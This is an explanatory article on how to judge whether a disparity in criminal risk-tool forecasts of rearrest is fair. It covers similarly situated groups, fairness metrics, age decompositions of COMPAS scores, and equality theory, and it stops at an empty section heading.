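# Similarly situated groups in algorithmic fairness: when a disparity in predicted rearrest rates is legitimate

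## What a disparity in predicted rearrest is, and what "similarly situated" means

In criminal justice, a risk assessment tool is a statistical procedure that estimates how likely police are to arrest a defendant again. "Defendant" here means anyone a tool assesses, whether or not a court has convicted them. Judges, prison officials and parole boards across the United States use these tools, which often predict rearrest for a larger share of one demographic group than of another. Much of the argument about the tools concerns this gap, or disparity. A disparity is a measured difference, and whether it is unfair depends on whether the groups are comparable, since they may differ in age, prior record and other things that predict rearrest. Lawyers call comparable groups "similarly situated".

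### What goes into a risk tool and what comes out

Risk assessment tools are used at several stages of a case. At an arraignment, normally within 48 hours of an arrest, a magistrate reads out the charges and decides whether to release the defendant, sometimes on bail, or hold them until the next court date. A tool used then estimates what will happen before trial. At sentencing and parole, the concern is the defendant's behavior over a longer period. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) lists tools for different stages: the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial, the commercial tool COMPAS at several stages including sentencing, and PATTERN for deciding which federal prisoners can earn time off.

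These tools are all built in roughly the same way. A developer starts with records of past defendants, which list covariates (characteristics such as age or number of prior arrests) and whether police arrested the person again within a follow-up period, often two years. A fitting procedure then finds the covariate weights that best reproduce those outcomes. The tool applies these weights to a new defendant's covariates to produce a probability or a points total. Most tools convert that number into a category such as low, moderate or high risk, using thresholds the developer chose. The labels can mislead. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, points out that fewer than one in five defendants in the top category of the federal courts' pretrial tool face a new charge while on release.

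COMPAS draws on criminal history, substance use, family, employment and living situation, according to the R Street Institute (2023), but its owner keeps the specific factors secret. The PSA's scoring rules are public, so anyone can calculate a score by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points that count toward the new-arrest score, including 2 for being 22 or younger, 3 for a pending charge and 1 for a prior misdemeanor conviction. With points for other factors, the maximum is 13, and the tool converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. A 30-year-old with a pending charge and one prior misdemeanor conviction has 4 points and scores 3 on the scale, while a 21-year-old with the same record has 6 points and scores 4.

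Race is not among the PSA's nine factors, and the Department of Justice reports that modern tools generally leave it out. But if one racial group has a larger share of defendants under 23, that group will score higher on average even if the groups' records are identical. The tool only produces scores. Local officials decide which release conditions go with which scores, and the judge may depart from them.

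### Reading the fairness measures off one table

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, derive the usual fairness measures from a cross-tabulation of forecasts against outcomes. The table below has that form, with invented numbers. It covers 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, two years after a tool assessed them.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
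|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, rearrest forecast | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Group A, no rearrest forecast | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Group B, rearrest forecast | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Group B, no rearrest forecast | 60 | 540 | 600 |

The base rate is the share of a group that police actually rearrested in the follow-up period. It is 18% for group A (180 of 1,000) and 26% for group B (260 of 1,000).

Prediction parity, also called demographic parity, holds when the tool forecasts rearrest for equal shares of each group. Here the shares are 20% and 40%, so it fails. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) states the same condition in terms of the favorable forecast, requiring that a low-risk forecast be statistically independent of race. This measure uses only the "Total" column. An auditor can check it on the day the tool makes its forecasts, but needs the outcomes to check any other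 measure.

Equalized odds requires the tool's error rates to be the same in both groups. The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool had predicted would be. It is 12% in group A (100 of 820) and 27% in group B (200 of 740). The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had predicted would not be. It is 44% in group A (80 of 180) and 23% in group B (60 of 260). Among people who are not rearrested, those in group B are thus more than twice as likely as those in group A to have been wrongly predicted to be rearrested.

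Calibration holds when people with the same risk score are rearrested at the same rate, whatever their group. It holds in the table, where half of those with a rearrest forecast and a tenth of those without one were rearrested in each group. Many writers add a stricter condition, that a score of 0.37 should go with a rearrest rate of 37%. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that calibration matters to whoever uses the score because, without it, two people with the same score have different true risks depending on their group, and decisions based on the score are less justified for one group than for the other.

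So the same tool, judged on the same outcomes, meets one of the three criteria and fails the other two. The best-known dispute in the field was over a similar case. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS's error rates in Broward County, Florida, differed between Black and White defendants. The developer, then called Northpointe, replied that Black and White defendants with high scores were rearrested at about the same rate. Both could be right, because when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect tool can meet any two of the three criteria together. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) traces this result to earlier work.

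### A gap in forecasts, a gap in rearrests, and unfairness

In the invented table, the gap in predicted rearrest rates is 20 percentage points and the gap in actual rearrest rates is 8. Neither gap is enough to determine whether the tool is unfair, though people often argue as if either were.

Predicted rearrest rates can differ between groups even when every forecast is correct. If the tool never made a mistake, it would forecast rearrest for exactly 18% of group A and 26% of group B. It would still violate prediction parity, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) observes of any case with unequal base rates. Closing the gap doesn't guarantee fairness either. A magistrate who flipped a coin for each defendant would achieve prediction parity, but the decisions would be arbitrary. Berk, Heidari and colleagues describe a worse way to equalize the rates,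 in which officials keep Muslim prisoners who pose no danger locked up so that equal proportions of Muslims and Christians go free.

Rearrest rates can also differ between groups with the same predicted risk. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) compared Black and White defendants whom COMPAS had placed in the same risk group. It detected no racial disparity in rearrest at short follow-up, but after about nine months one became detectable in the low-risk group, and it persisted when the scores were divided more finely. Factors outside the score, possibly housing or employment, may have contributed. Rearrests also depend on what police do as well as what defendants do, so a gap in rearrests does not necessarily reflect a gap in offending.

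Calling a disparity unfair is a separate claim from saying that either gap exists. It means that the groups should have received the same forecasts, and it depends on a view about which differences between them ought to count.

### The age example

*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical tool that forecasts far more rearrests among Black defendants than among White defendants, and so fails prediction parity. But the Black defendants in the data may be younger, and the algorithm may have correctly picked up that younger people commit more violent crime. In that case, according to the paper, the two groups are not similarly situated, and nobody can determine whether the disparity is unfair until someone accounts for the difference in age.

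Their own data resemble this hypothetical. The sample covers 300,000 people at arraignment in one large American city, and the algorithm predicts who will be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months of release. Before any adjustment for differences between the groups, it forecast such an arrest for 28% of White defendants and 41% of Black defendants. The actual figures were 7.5% and 11%. The forecasts are much higher because the researchers set the algorithm to treat a missed violent arrest as about eight times worse than a false alarm. The Black defendants were somewhat younger on average, and the difference was largest at the youngest ages, where risk is highest.

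Berk and colleagues call the difference in base rates slight and the difference in forecasts substantial. That is true in percentage points (3.5 versus 13), but the ratios are nearly identical, with the Black figure about one and a half times the White figure in both. The forecasts scaled up a difference already present in the arrests, so the tool did not create a racial difference where the outcomes had none. This comparison does not explain where the difference in outcomes came from.

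In the same data, Black defendants also had more prior arrests for violence and had faced their first adult charge at a younger age. Like age, each of these differences could account for part of the gap, but each raises its own doubt about whether it should be allowed to justify it. Few people think a court is being racist when it considers that a defendant is 19. A long arrest record is a harder case, because Berk and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing may have lengthened it.

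If unfairness "cannot be determined" until age is dealt with, the raw gap alone does not show discrimination, nor does the groups' difference in age rule it out. How much of the gap age explains has to be measured, and the hypothetical includes no such measurement.

### Comparable people and comparable groups

The term "similarly situated" comes from equal protection law. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause requires the government to treat similarly situated people the same. Two people or groups are similarly situated when they are alike in every respect that ought to matter for the decision. No two defendants are alike in every respect, so someone must decide which respects should count.

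"Similarly situated" can be applied to individuals, so that similar defendants should receive similar forecasts. To check this, an auditor needs a measure of how similar two defendants are. The obvious choice is distance in the space of covariates, but that depends on the units. For example, a 20-year-old with two prior arrests could be compared with a 24-year-old with two priors and a 20-year-old with five. If age is measured in years, the distances are 4 and 3, so the 20-year-old with five priors is the closer match. If age is measured in decades, the distances are 0.4 and 3, so the 24-year-old is closer. Berk, Heidari and colleagues say that standardizing the units only hides the problem without solving it.

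In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) tried to settle part of the question by asking people. Their 234 participants each judged 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with nearly the same criminal history, where a model had rated one low risk and the other high. Some participants saw only the criminal history; others also saw race, age or sex. Depending on the condition, participants rated the opposite forecasts fair 54% to 58% of the time, and the differences between conditions were not significant. Their optional written comments differed more. Of the 66 that mentioned age, 62% used it to defend the different forecasts, while none of the 13 that mentioned race did so. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a measure of similarity should include age and sex and ignore race. The ratings do not support that conclusion,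 which rests on the comments and on legal argument. It is also awkward for the whole approach that participants accepted opposite forecasts more than half the time for people with almost the same record.

Two groups are similarly situated when their covariates have the same distribution. A 19-year-old Black defendant may be similarly situated to a White defendant who matches him exactly, but Black and White defendants as groups are not similarly situated if one group has a larger share of 19-year-olds. Equal protection law can also compare groups. In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), a case about school sports, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a classification by sex without requiring an individual-by-individual comparison. Berk and colleagues compare only groups because, they argue, there is no agreed scale of similarity between individuals, and they make no claim about whether any particular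 defendant is treated fairly.

A formal criterion connects the two levels. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes conditional statistical parity, which relaxes prediction parity by letting a set of legitimate features affect the decision. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a forecast of rearrest, $G$ for the group, and $L$ for the allowable covariates, those on which a difference between groups is an accepted reason for different forecasts. The condition is

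$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid L=l,\ G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid L=l,\ G=B) \quad \text{for every value } l.$$

The same forecasts can pass or fail depending on what $L$ contains. If $L$ is empty, the condition is just prediction parity. If $L$ contains only age, the tool must predict rearrest for the same share of 19-year-olds in each group, the same share of 40-year-olds, and so on. If $L$ contains every covariate the tool uses, any tool that doesn't use race, such as the PSA, passes automatically, however large the raw gap.

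Judging a disparity therefore takes several steps, and their order matters:

1. Measure the gap in forecasts, and keep it apart from the gap in rearrests.
2. Find out how much of it comes from age, how much from prior record, and how much from anything else.
3. Decide which of those differences may justify different forecasts, and who has the standing to decide it.
4. Adjust for the allowable differences, by comparing like with like or by changing the forecasts themselves.
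5. Check whether a rearrest and a risk score mean the same thing in each group, since an adjusted figure built on arrests that police made unevenly may still mislead.

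## Measuring how much of a disparity comes from age

Demographers and economists have a standard way to calculate how much of a gap in forecasts comes from one group being younger than the other. For each group, the calculation requires the share of members at each age and the share of members at that age whom the tool flags as high risk.

### Splitting the gap

The figures in this table are invented.

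| | Share under 25 | Flagged, under 25 | Flagged, 25 and over | Flagged, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 55% | 25% | 37% |
| Group B | 20% | 50% | 20% | 26% |

Group A's overall rate is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 25% = 37%, and group B's is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%. The gap is 11 percentage points.

To find how much of the gap comes from age, we can give group A the age mix of group B and keep A's flag rate in each age band the same. The tool would then flag 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 25% = 31% of group A instead of 37%, so 6 of the 11 points come from the age mix. The other 5 points, from 31% to 26%, arise because the tool flags members of group A more often than members of group B in the same age band. Demographers call the 31% an age-standardized rate, and they use such rates to compare death rates in countries with different age mixes.

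In symbols, let $p_A(a)$ be the share of group A at age $a$, $r_A(a)$ the share of those people whom the tool flags, and $R_A$ the share it flags overall, with the same notation for B. Then

$$R_A - R_B = \underbrace{\sum_a \big[p_A(a)-p_B(a)\big]\,r_A(a)}_{\text{age mix}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a p_B(a)\,\big[r_A(a)-r_B(a)\big]}_{\text{different rates at the same age}}.$$

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa set out this kind of decomposition in 1955. Her method sorts people into cells, such as under-25s with no prior arrests, and with several covariates there are soon too few people in each cell. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a version for wage gaps that avoids cells. It fits a regression in each group and works with the average covariates $\bar{X}$ and the fitted coefficients $\beta$:

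$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = (\bar{X}_A-\bar{X}_B)^\top\beta_A + \bar{X}_B^\top(\beta_A-\beta_B).$$

This version can handle age, sex and prior record together, but the analyst has to assume the shape of the relationship between each covariate and the outcome, for example that risk falls by the same amount with every year of age.

The 5 points that age does not explain include the effect of every other difference between the groups, so they are not a measure of discrimination. Group A's 22-year-olds may have longer records than group B's, or the tool may treat 22-year-olds who differ only in group differently. The calculation can't distinguish these possibilities.

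The split can also depend on which group serves as the baseline. Giving group B the ages of group A raises B's figure to 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%, which is 6 points above 26%. Here both calculations attribute 6 points to age because the tool flags group A 5 points more often in both age bands. If the tool instead flagged 70% of A's under-25s and 15% of A's older members, A's total would still be 37% and the gap would still be 11 points. With B's ages, A's figure would then be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 15% = 26%, the same as B's, so age would appear to explain the entire gap. But B's figure with A's ages would still be 32%, and by that calculation age would explain 6 of the 11 points.

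Both answers are arithmetically correct. They differ because being under 25 adds 55 points to a defendant's chance of a flag in group A and 30 points in group B. Analysts often average the two answers, which here gives 8.5 points for age. Others report the 5-point difference between the answers separately, as an interaction. An auditor who reports only one baseline could say that differences between the groups' rates at the same age contribute nothing, even though the tool flags young members of A 20 points more often than young members of B, and older members of A 5 points less often than older members of B.

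### How a cut-off magnifies a small difference

The share of a group that a tool flags depends on the tool's threshold as well as the group's risk. Suppose the risk of rearrest in both groups is 12% for defendants under 25 and 6% for older ones, and each group has the same age mix as before. The expected rearrest rate is then 8.4% in group A and 7.2% in group B, a gap of 1.2 points. A tool with a threshold of 10% flags everyone under 25 and nobody else, which is 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

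So a gap of 1.2 points in risk becomes a gap of 20 points in forecasts, even though the tool estimated every defendant's risk correctly. A different threshold can remove the gap in forecasts, since the tool flags everyone at 5% and no one at 15%.

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give a more extreme case in *Mind the Gap*. A company has hired 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants. If it replaces its recruiters with an accurate model that uses only the applicant's sex, and accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%, it will hire every man and no women. To measure the effect of the cutoff, they subtract each person's predicted probability from their yes-or-no forecast, counted as 1 or 0, and call the result the margin complement. In the age example, it is 0.88 for a defendant under 25 and −0.06 for an older one, which averages 0.316 in group A and 0.128 in group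 B. The difference between the groups is 18.8 points, and adding the 1.2-point difference in risk gives the full 20-point disparity.

An age decomposition of those forecasts would attribute all 20 points to the age mix, because the tool flags both groups at the same rate within each age band. But the groups' risk differed by only 1.2 points before someone chose the cut-off. People who accept age as a reason for different forecasts may not accept a gap nearly 17 times the difference in risk. Plecko and Bareinboim want regulators to decide separately whether a tool may reproduce a difference that exists in the outcomes and whether the cut-off may enlarge it. They start from business necessity, the doctrine in American employment law that can excuse a practice with unequal effects if the business needs it. Their weak version of the doctrine allows only the first, while their strong version allows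 both.

### ProPublica's regressions

ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS in Broward County is the best-known attempt to adjust a real disparity for age. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and labels scores of 1 to 4 "low". Responsibly's *Demo*, a rerun of the analysis with an open-source toolkit, gives the raw figures for the main regression sample of 6,172 people. COMPAS scored 57.6% of Black defendants and 33.1% of White defendants above "low", a gap of 24.5 percentage points. Within two years, 52.3% of Black defendants and 39.1% of White defendants were rearrested, a gap of 13.2 points.

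ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression, a model in which each covariate adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of a score above "low". The controls were sex, number of prior offenses, whether the current charge was a misdemeanor, whether the person was rearrested within two years, and age in three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477, so their odds of a higher score were $e^{0.477} = 1.61$ times those of White defendants with the same values of the controls. Without controls, the ratio is about 2.7. The two ratios are only roughly comparable, since adding covariates can change an odds ratio even when the groups don't differ on them, but the controls seem to explain much of the raw gap and leave much of it unexplained.

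ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That figure is correct for the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later rearrest. His estimated chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is White and 25.9% if he is Black. For an otherwise identical man under 25, the chances are 44.6% and 56.4%, so the Black defendant is 27% more likely to get a higher score. The percentage depends on which defendants are compared, even though the model applies the same odds ratio for race to all of them.

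For COMPAS's violent crime score, ProPublica used a sample of 4,020 people and found a coefficient of 0.659 for being Black rather than white. The odds ratio is 1.93, and ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher score. Age had a larger coefficient than race in both regressions. Being under 25 rather than 25 to 45 had a coefficient of 1.308 for the general score and 3.146 for the violent score.

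In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp called the statistics in ProPublica's analysis faulty and concluded that the analysis had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. A more specific objection, about age, came later.

### Reconstructing how COMPAS uses age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica got the role of age wrong, and that COMPAS need not depend on race except through age and criminal history. The COMPAS formula is secret, so they had to infer the role of age from the scores.

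The company's guide for practitioners gives the violent score as a weighted sum that falls with age and age at first arrest, and rises with scales for violence, education and work, and noncompliance. If a defendant's first arrest is the current one and they have the lowest value on every scale, their score should reflect age alone. If there is someone like this at nearly every age, the lowest score at each age shows how COMPAS uses age. If the guide's formula were literally true, those lowest scores would lie on a straight line.

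The lowest scores at each age follow a bent line. For the general score, each extra year lowers the raw score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violent score bends much more sharply, falling by 0.205 a year until about age 22 and by only 0.026 a year after 48. Rudin and colleagues fitted these curves to 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent score. They could not fully check that these people had the lowest value on every input other than age, because their data lacked the 12 questionnaire items on education and work and the 10 on substance abuse.

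If these curves are right, ProPublica's age bands were too wide. The median Black defendant in the data was 27 and the median White defendant was 33. The regression treated them as the same age because both fall between 25 and 45, but on the reconstructed curve their raw general scores differ by 0.34 points. The regression also couldn't distinguish an 18-year-old from a 24-year-old, whose scores on the violent curve differ by 0.92 points, nearly as much as the 1.09 points between ages 25 and 45. Since the Black defendants were younger, the race variable could reflect age differences that the bands missed.

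Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each COMPAS score and used four methods to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 with a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted decision trees. The other results were similar, and the researchers concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

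That conclusion is stronger than the results support. Race improved the predictions in all eight comparisons, by about 2% to 3%, and a small reduction in error can accompany a sizable average difference between groups. If two groups of equal size are alike in everything else the model uses, and knowing a defendant's group cuts the error from 0.573 to 0.562, a rough calculation puts the difference between their average scores at about 0.22 points. On the reconstructed curve, a four-year age difference changes a young defendant's score by the same amount.

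A remaining difference could come from the answers to the missing questions on work, education and drugs, which Rudin and colleagues expect to be highly correlated with race. It would not mean that COMPAS uses race, which is not among its inputs.

They also tested a very simple rule that predicts a rearrest for anyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for White defendants. A difference in ages can therefore produce the pattern of errors for which COMPAS was criticized, even when the tool uses no other covariate. In the abstract, they call this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, but ProPublica's figures put the COMPAS gaps at about 20 points, so the age rule's gaps are roughly half as large.

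### The replies, and later estimates

The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the article with six replies. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza wrote for Northpointe, the owner of COMPAS, and Rudin and colleagues quote them at length in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Northpointe objected that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken "a clearly informal description" for a full account of the model, and that a guide for practitioners was no place to discuss how variables were transformed. It did not defend a linear relationship between age and the score. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide contains an equation, and took the reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age.

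Jackson and Mendoza had a better objection to the test for any remaining influence of age after the subtraction. The models "without age" still included age at first arrest, which carries much of the same information. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, a relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer. This weakens their claim that COMPAS depends little on criminal history. It also matters for the question of race, because any part of criminal history that the model measures badly can appear as an effect of race.

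The other replies were mostly about secrecy and the use of risk scores. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Alexandra Chouldechova agreed that transparency is fundamentally important but argued that a public formula is not enough, because algorithms inform decisions about defendants without making them.

Later work on the Broward data has not settled whether a racial difference remains. Plecko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* separates the racial gap into a part that runs through age and sex, a part that runs through criminal record and current charge, and a remaining "direct" part. The direct part was distinguishable from zero in the COMPAS predictions but not in actual rearrests. Their earlier paper, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), also found a direct part in the predictions. It detected no significant difference between predictions and rearrests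 in the part due to age and sex (p = 0.30), so on this evidence COMPAS did not exaggerate the effect of the groups' different ages. The direct part is only what the recorded covariates don't explain, and the unseen questionnaire answers could again be responsible for it. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) uses a different method and also reports statistically significant racial effects.

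In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) estimated only the part of the racial association that runs through age and sex. They put it at −0.026 and attributed −0.022 of that, or about 85%, to age. The calculation leaves out prior record and the direct part of the association, so 85% is not age's share of the whole racial gap. In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), removing the influence of age and sex from a prediction model reduced the group difference by 3%, compared with 5% for removing the influence of prior record and charge.

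Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, give a larger figure for age, but it measures variation among individuals rather than the gap between groups. They estimate that age band explains 0.128 of the variation in actual two-year rearrest, race 0.050 and sex 0.034. A covariate can predict rearrest very well and still contribute nothing to a gap between groups if it is distributed the same way in each group. The simulation behind these figures also draws each person's race and age independently, which removes the age difference between racial groups that a decomposition is meant to measure.

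### Straight lines, broad bands and curves

ProPublica grouped age into bands, but Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) claimed in the preprint of their article that it had assumed age had a linear effect. They corrected this in the published version. Age bands and a linear age term can both distort the estimate for race, but in different ways.

A straight line gives every year of age the same effect. If the real curve is steep among the young and flat among the old, the best-fitting line will be too low for the youngest and oldest defendants and too high for those in the middle. A group with many 19-year-olds or many 60-year-olds will then seem to have higher scores than expected for its ages, so the estimated racial difference can be too large or too small.

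Bands allow for a bend but assume that everyone within a band is alike. When the younger group is also younger inside each band, some of the effect of age ends up in the part of the gap that age supposedly doesn't explain. The invented example at the start of this section can show how much. Suppose that the tool in fact flags both groups at identical rates, and that these are the rates and ages in finer bands:

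| Age | Flagged in either group | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 22–24 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 25–34 | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| 35 and over | 15% | 30% | 60% |

These figures are consistent with the first table. The tool flags 55% of under-25s in A and 50% in B, 25% of older members in A and 20% in B, and 37% of A and 26% of B overall. Age explained 6 of the 11 points with two bands and explains all 11 with four. The other 5 points, which looked like different treatment at the same age, came from age differences within the two original bands.

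The COMPAS data may or may not behave like this. Rudin and colleagues wrote that it was "easily possible" for race to appear significant because of the bands. That is a reason to distrust the coefficient of 0.477, but it doesn't establish the size of the error. An analyst can check for this problem by repeating the decomposition with narrower bands, or with a curve made of joined straight lines, until the unexplained part stops shrinking. The amount of data limits how narrow the bands or line segments can be. ProPublica's main sample had 1,347 defendants under 25, an average of fewer than 200 for each year of age from 18 to 24, before any division by race. Matching Black and White defendants of nearly the same age avoids the choice of a curve, but it also requires enough people at each age.

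## Is deciding which groups are comparable a technical or a moral question?

After working out how much of a disparity comes from age, an analyst still has to decide whether age justifies it. Berk and colleagues argue that statistical methods cannot make that decision. They say that candidate confounders, which here are covariates that differ between racial groups and also predict rearrest, have "normative as well as causal content", and that people who disagree about fairness often disagree from the start about what "similarly situated" means. Researchers on fair algorithms, they write, mostly treat comparability as a technical problem of adjusting for confounders.

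### The premises

Berk and colleagues make the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. A difference in forecasts between two groups is unfair only if the groups are similarly situated.
2. No two groups are alike in everything, so they can be similarly situated only with respect to a chosen list of covariates.
3. Analysts can learn from data which covariates predict rearrest and which differ between the groups.
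4. They cannot learn from data which of those differences ought to excuse a difference in forecasts.
5. Different lists can lead to opposite verdicts on the same forecasts.

If all of this is true, deciding whether a disparity is legitimate depends partly on a moral judgment, even when every number is correct.

The argument that this is a moral question depends mostly on the claim that we can't learn from data which differences ought to count. Suppose, for example, that 40% of group A and 25% of group B have a certain trait. In both groups, police rearrest 30% of the people with the trait and 10% of the people without it, and a tool flags everyone who has it. The tool is calibrated, and its flag rate is 15 percentage points higher for group A than for group B. An auditor who treats the trait as an allowable covariate will compare people who have it with each other, and people who lack it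 with each other, and find no gap, while an auditor who doesn't will report a gap of 15 points.

Suppose a trait accounts for the gap in predicted rearrest rates between two groups. The trait could be two or more prior arrests, an address in a particular neighborhood, or a father who went to prison, and the numbers are the same in all three cases. Many people would accept the gap if the trait were prior arrests but reject it if the trait were a father's imprisonment. Their reason for judging the two cases differently can't come from the data, which are identical.

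More data might help, for example on whether police make arrests more readily in some neighborhoods, but only for someone who already thinks that uneven policing should reduce the weight given to an arrest record. Berk and colleagues give the example of juvenile records. Whether these should count depends partly on how the law relates a young person's maturity to blame. Psychologists can measure how mature 15-year-olds are, but the measurement doesn't determine how much less blame an immature person deserves.

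Data can still rule out candidate covariates, so fairness isn't a matter of taste. If a covariate has no connection with rearrest, a difference in it can't justify a difference in forecasts of rearrest, whatever anyone's moral views.

### The puzzle about criminal records

Official sentencing guidelines often prescribe the same sentence for defendants with the same convictions and the same criminal record. They treat race, gender and income as "extralegal", meaning a court should ignore them. Berk and colleagues ask whether criminal records should be extralegal too if they are themselves largely a product of race, gender and income. They find no satisfactory answer in the literature.

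The puzzle relies on an unstated rule that if a court must ignore something, it must also ignore whatever results from it. This rule is too strong. Men have longer records than women, but few people would say a court should therefore disregard a man's convictions. Berk and colleagues argue that the gender gap in imprisonment should not be blamed on unfairness alone, because men have always committed the vast majority of violent crimes.

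A more plausible rule would discount only the part of a person's record that reflects how officials treated them rather than what they did. If police arrested Black residents more often for the same conduct, the extra arrests would not count. This rule does not settle how to treat crimes that poverty and segregation made more likely. Statisticians can try to estimate how many arrests fall into each category, but a court would still have to decide which rule to adopt.

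Berk and colleagues offer "a pragmatic way forward" rather than a solution, but their method still commits them to an answer about which covariates can justify a disparity. It replaces the covariates of Black defendants until the two groups have the same distribution. In their toy example, an 18-year-old Black defendant with three prior robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 receives the values of a 20-year-old White defendant with one prior robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16. Because the method replaces both age and criminal record, neither can justify a difference in the groups' forecasts. In effect, the list of allowable covariates is empty. This is hard to reconcile with their opening example, where a difference in age prevented anyone from calling the gap unfair.

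### Equal in what respect?

The argument is much older than risk assessment. In the *Politics*, Aristotle accepts that equals should receive equal shares, then asks in what respect they must be equal. He says the best flutes should go to the best flute players rather than the best-born, because noble birth does not make anyone play better. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he adds that everyone thinks shares should follow merit, but supporters of democracy, oligarchy and aristocracy disagree about what merit is.

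Flutes are an easy case because everyone knows what they are for. Joseph Tussman and Jacobus tenBroek applied the same idea to American law in *The Equal Protection of the Laws* (1949). A law picks out people by some trait to deal with a "mischief", and people are similarly situated if they are alike with respect to that purpose. The law is under-inclusive if it misses people who cause the mischief, and over-inclusive if it catches people who don't. For a risk tool, the trait is a high score and the mischief is a future rearrest, so false negatives make the tool under-inclusive and false positives make it over-inclusive.

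Courts still reason this way. According to *The Two Versions of Rational-basis Review and Same-sex Relationships*, whether people over fifty are similarly situated to people under fifty depends on the law's purpose. But someone has to choose that purpose first, and criminal justice has several. Being 19 counts against a defendant if a sentence is meant to prevent crime, because young people are rearrested more often, but it counts in the defendant's favor if the sentence is meant to match punishment to blame. No study of rearrest can settle which purpose should prevail.

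In *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), the law professor Peter Westen went further and argued that "treat likes alike" has no content. The principle applies to nobody if "alike" means alike in every respect, and it requires the same treatment for everyone if being alike in some respect is enough. "Alike" must therefore mean "morally alike", and to know who is morally alike we need a rule about how to treat people. Once we have that rule, we can apply it to each person, and equality adds nothing. For example, if the law allows detention only above a certain level of risk, a defendant below that level can object to detention without mentioning anyone else. William Cohen's *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?* relates this argument to constitutional law. On this view, a court cannot use the idea of equality to determine whether two people are similarly situated.

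One reply was that applying a rule also requires judgments of likeness. Steven Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"* (1982), asks whether the constitutional protection for "the freedom of speech" covers hanging a state governor in effigy. The words of the rule don't settle this, so a judge has to decide whether hanging an effigy is more like criticizing the governor in a speech or more like hanging a person. If equality fails Westen's test, rules fail it too, so Burton rejects the test.

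Erwin Chemerinsky replied that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient. He argued that we still need it to recognize that treating people differently matters at all. Anthony D'Amato, in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, offered a single counterexample, since one would be enough to refute such an absolute claim. Westen answered both in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) and kept his position.

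Cases of error are the hardest for Westen's view. Suppose two twins commit a crime together, and a judge mistakenly gives one of them probation when the correct sentence is prison. The rule about the crime gives the second twin no claim to probation, so any claim he has comes from his brother's treatment. Peters (2000) attacks this kind of reasoning, which he calls "prescriptive equality", in reply to Kenneth Simons's defense of it.

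The proposal by Berk and colleagues depends on something like the second twin's claim. They aim to treat Black defendants as White defendants are treated, and they say explicitly that the tool used for White defendants may have significant defects, so long as it is the customary procedure in that jurisdiction. If how someone else is treated does not matter morally in itself, it is hard to see why a defective procedure should be the target for anyone.

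Westen and his critics mostly agree on the point that matters most for risk tools, which is that the standard for who counts as alike has to come from outside the idea of equality. Chemerinsky concedes this even while defending equality. Equality may add a presumption that a gap needs a justification, which affects who has to prove what in court.

### How courts have chosen

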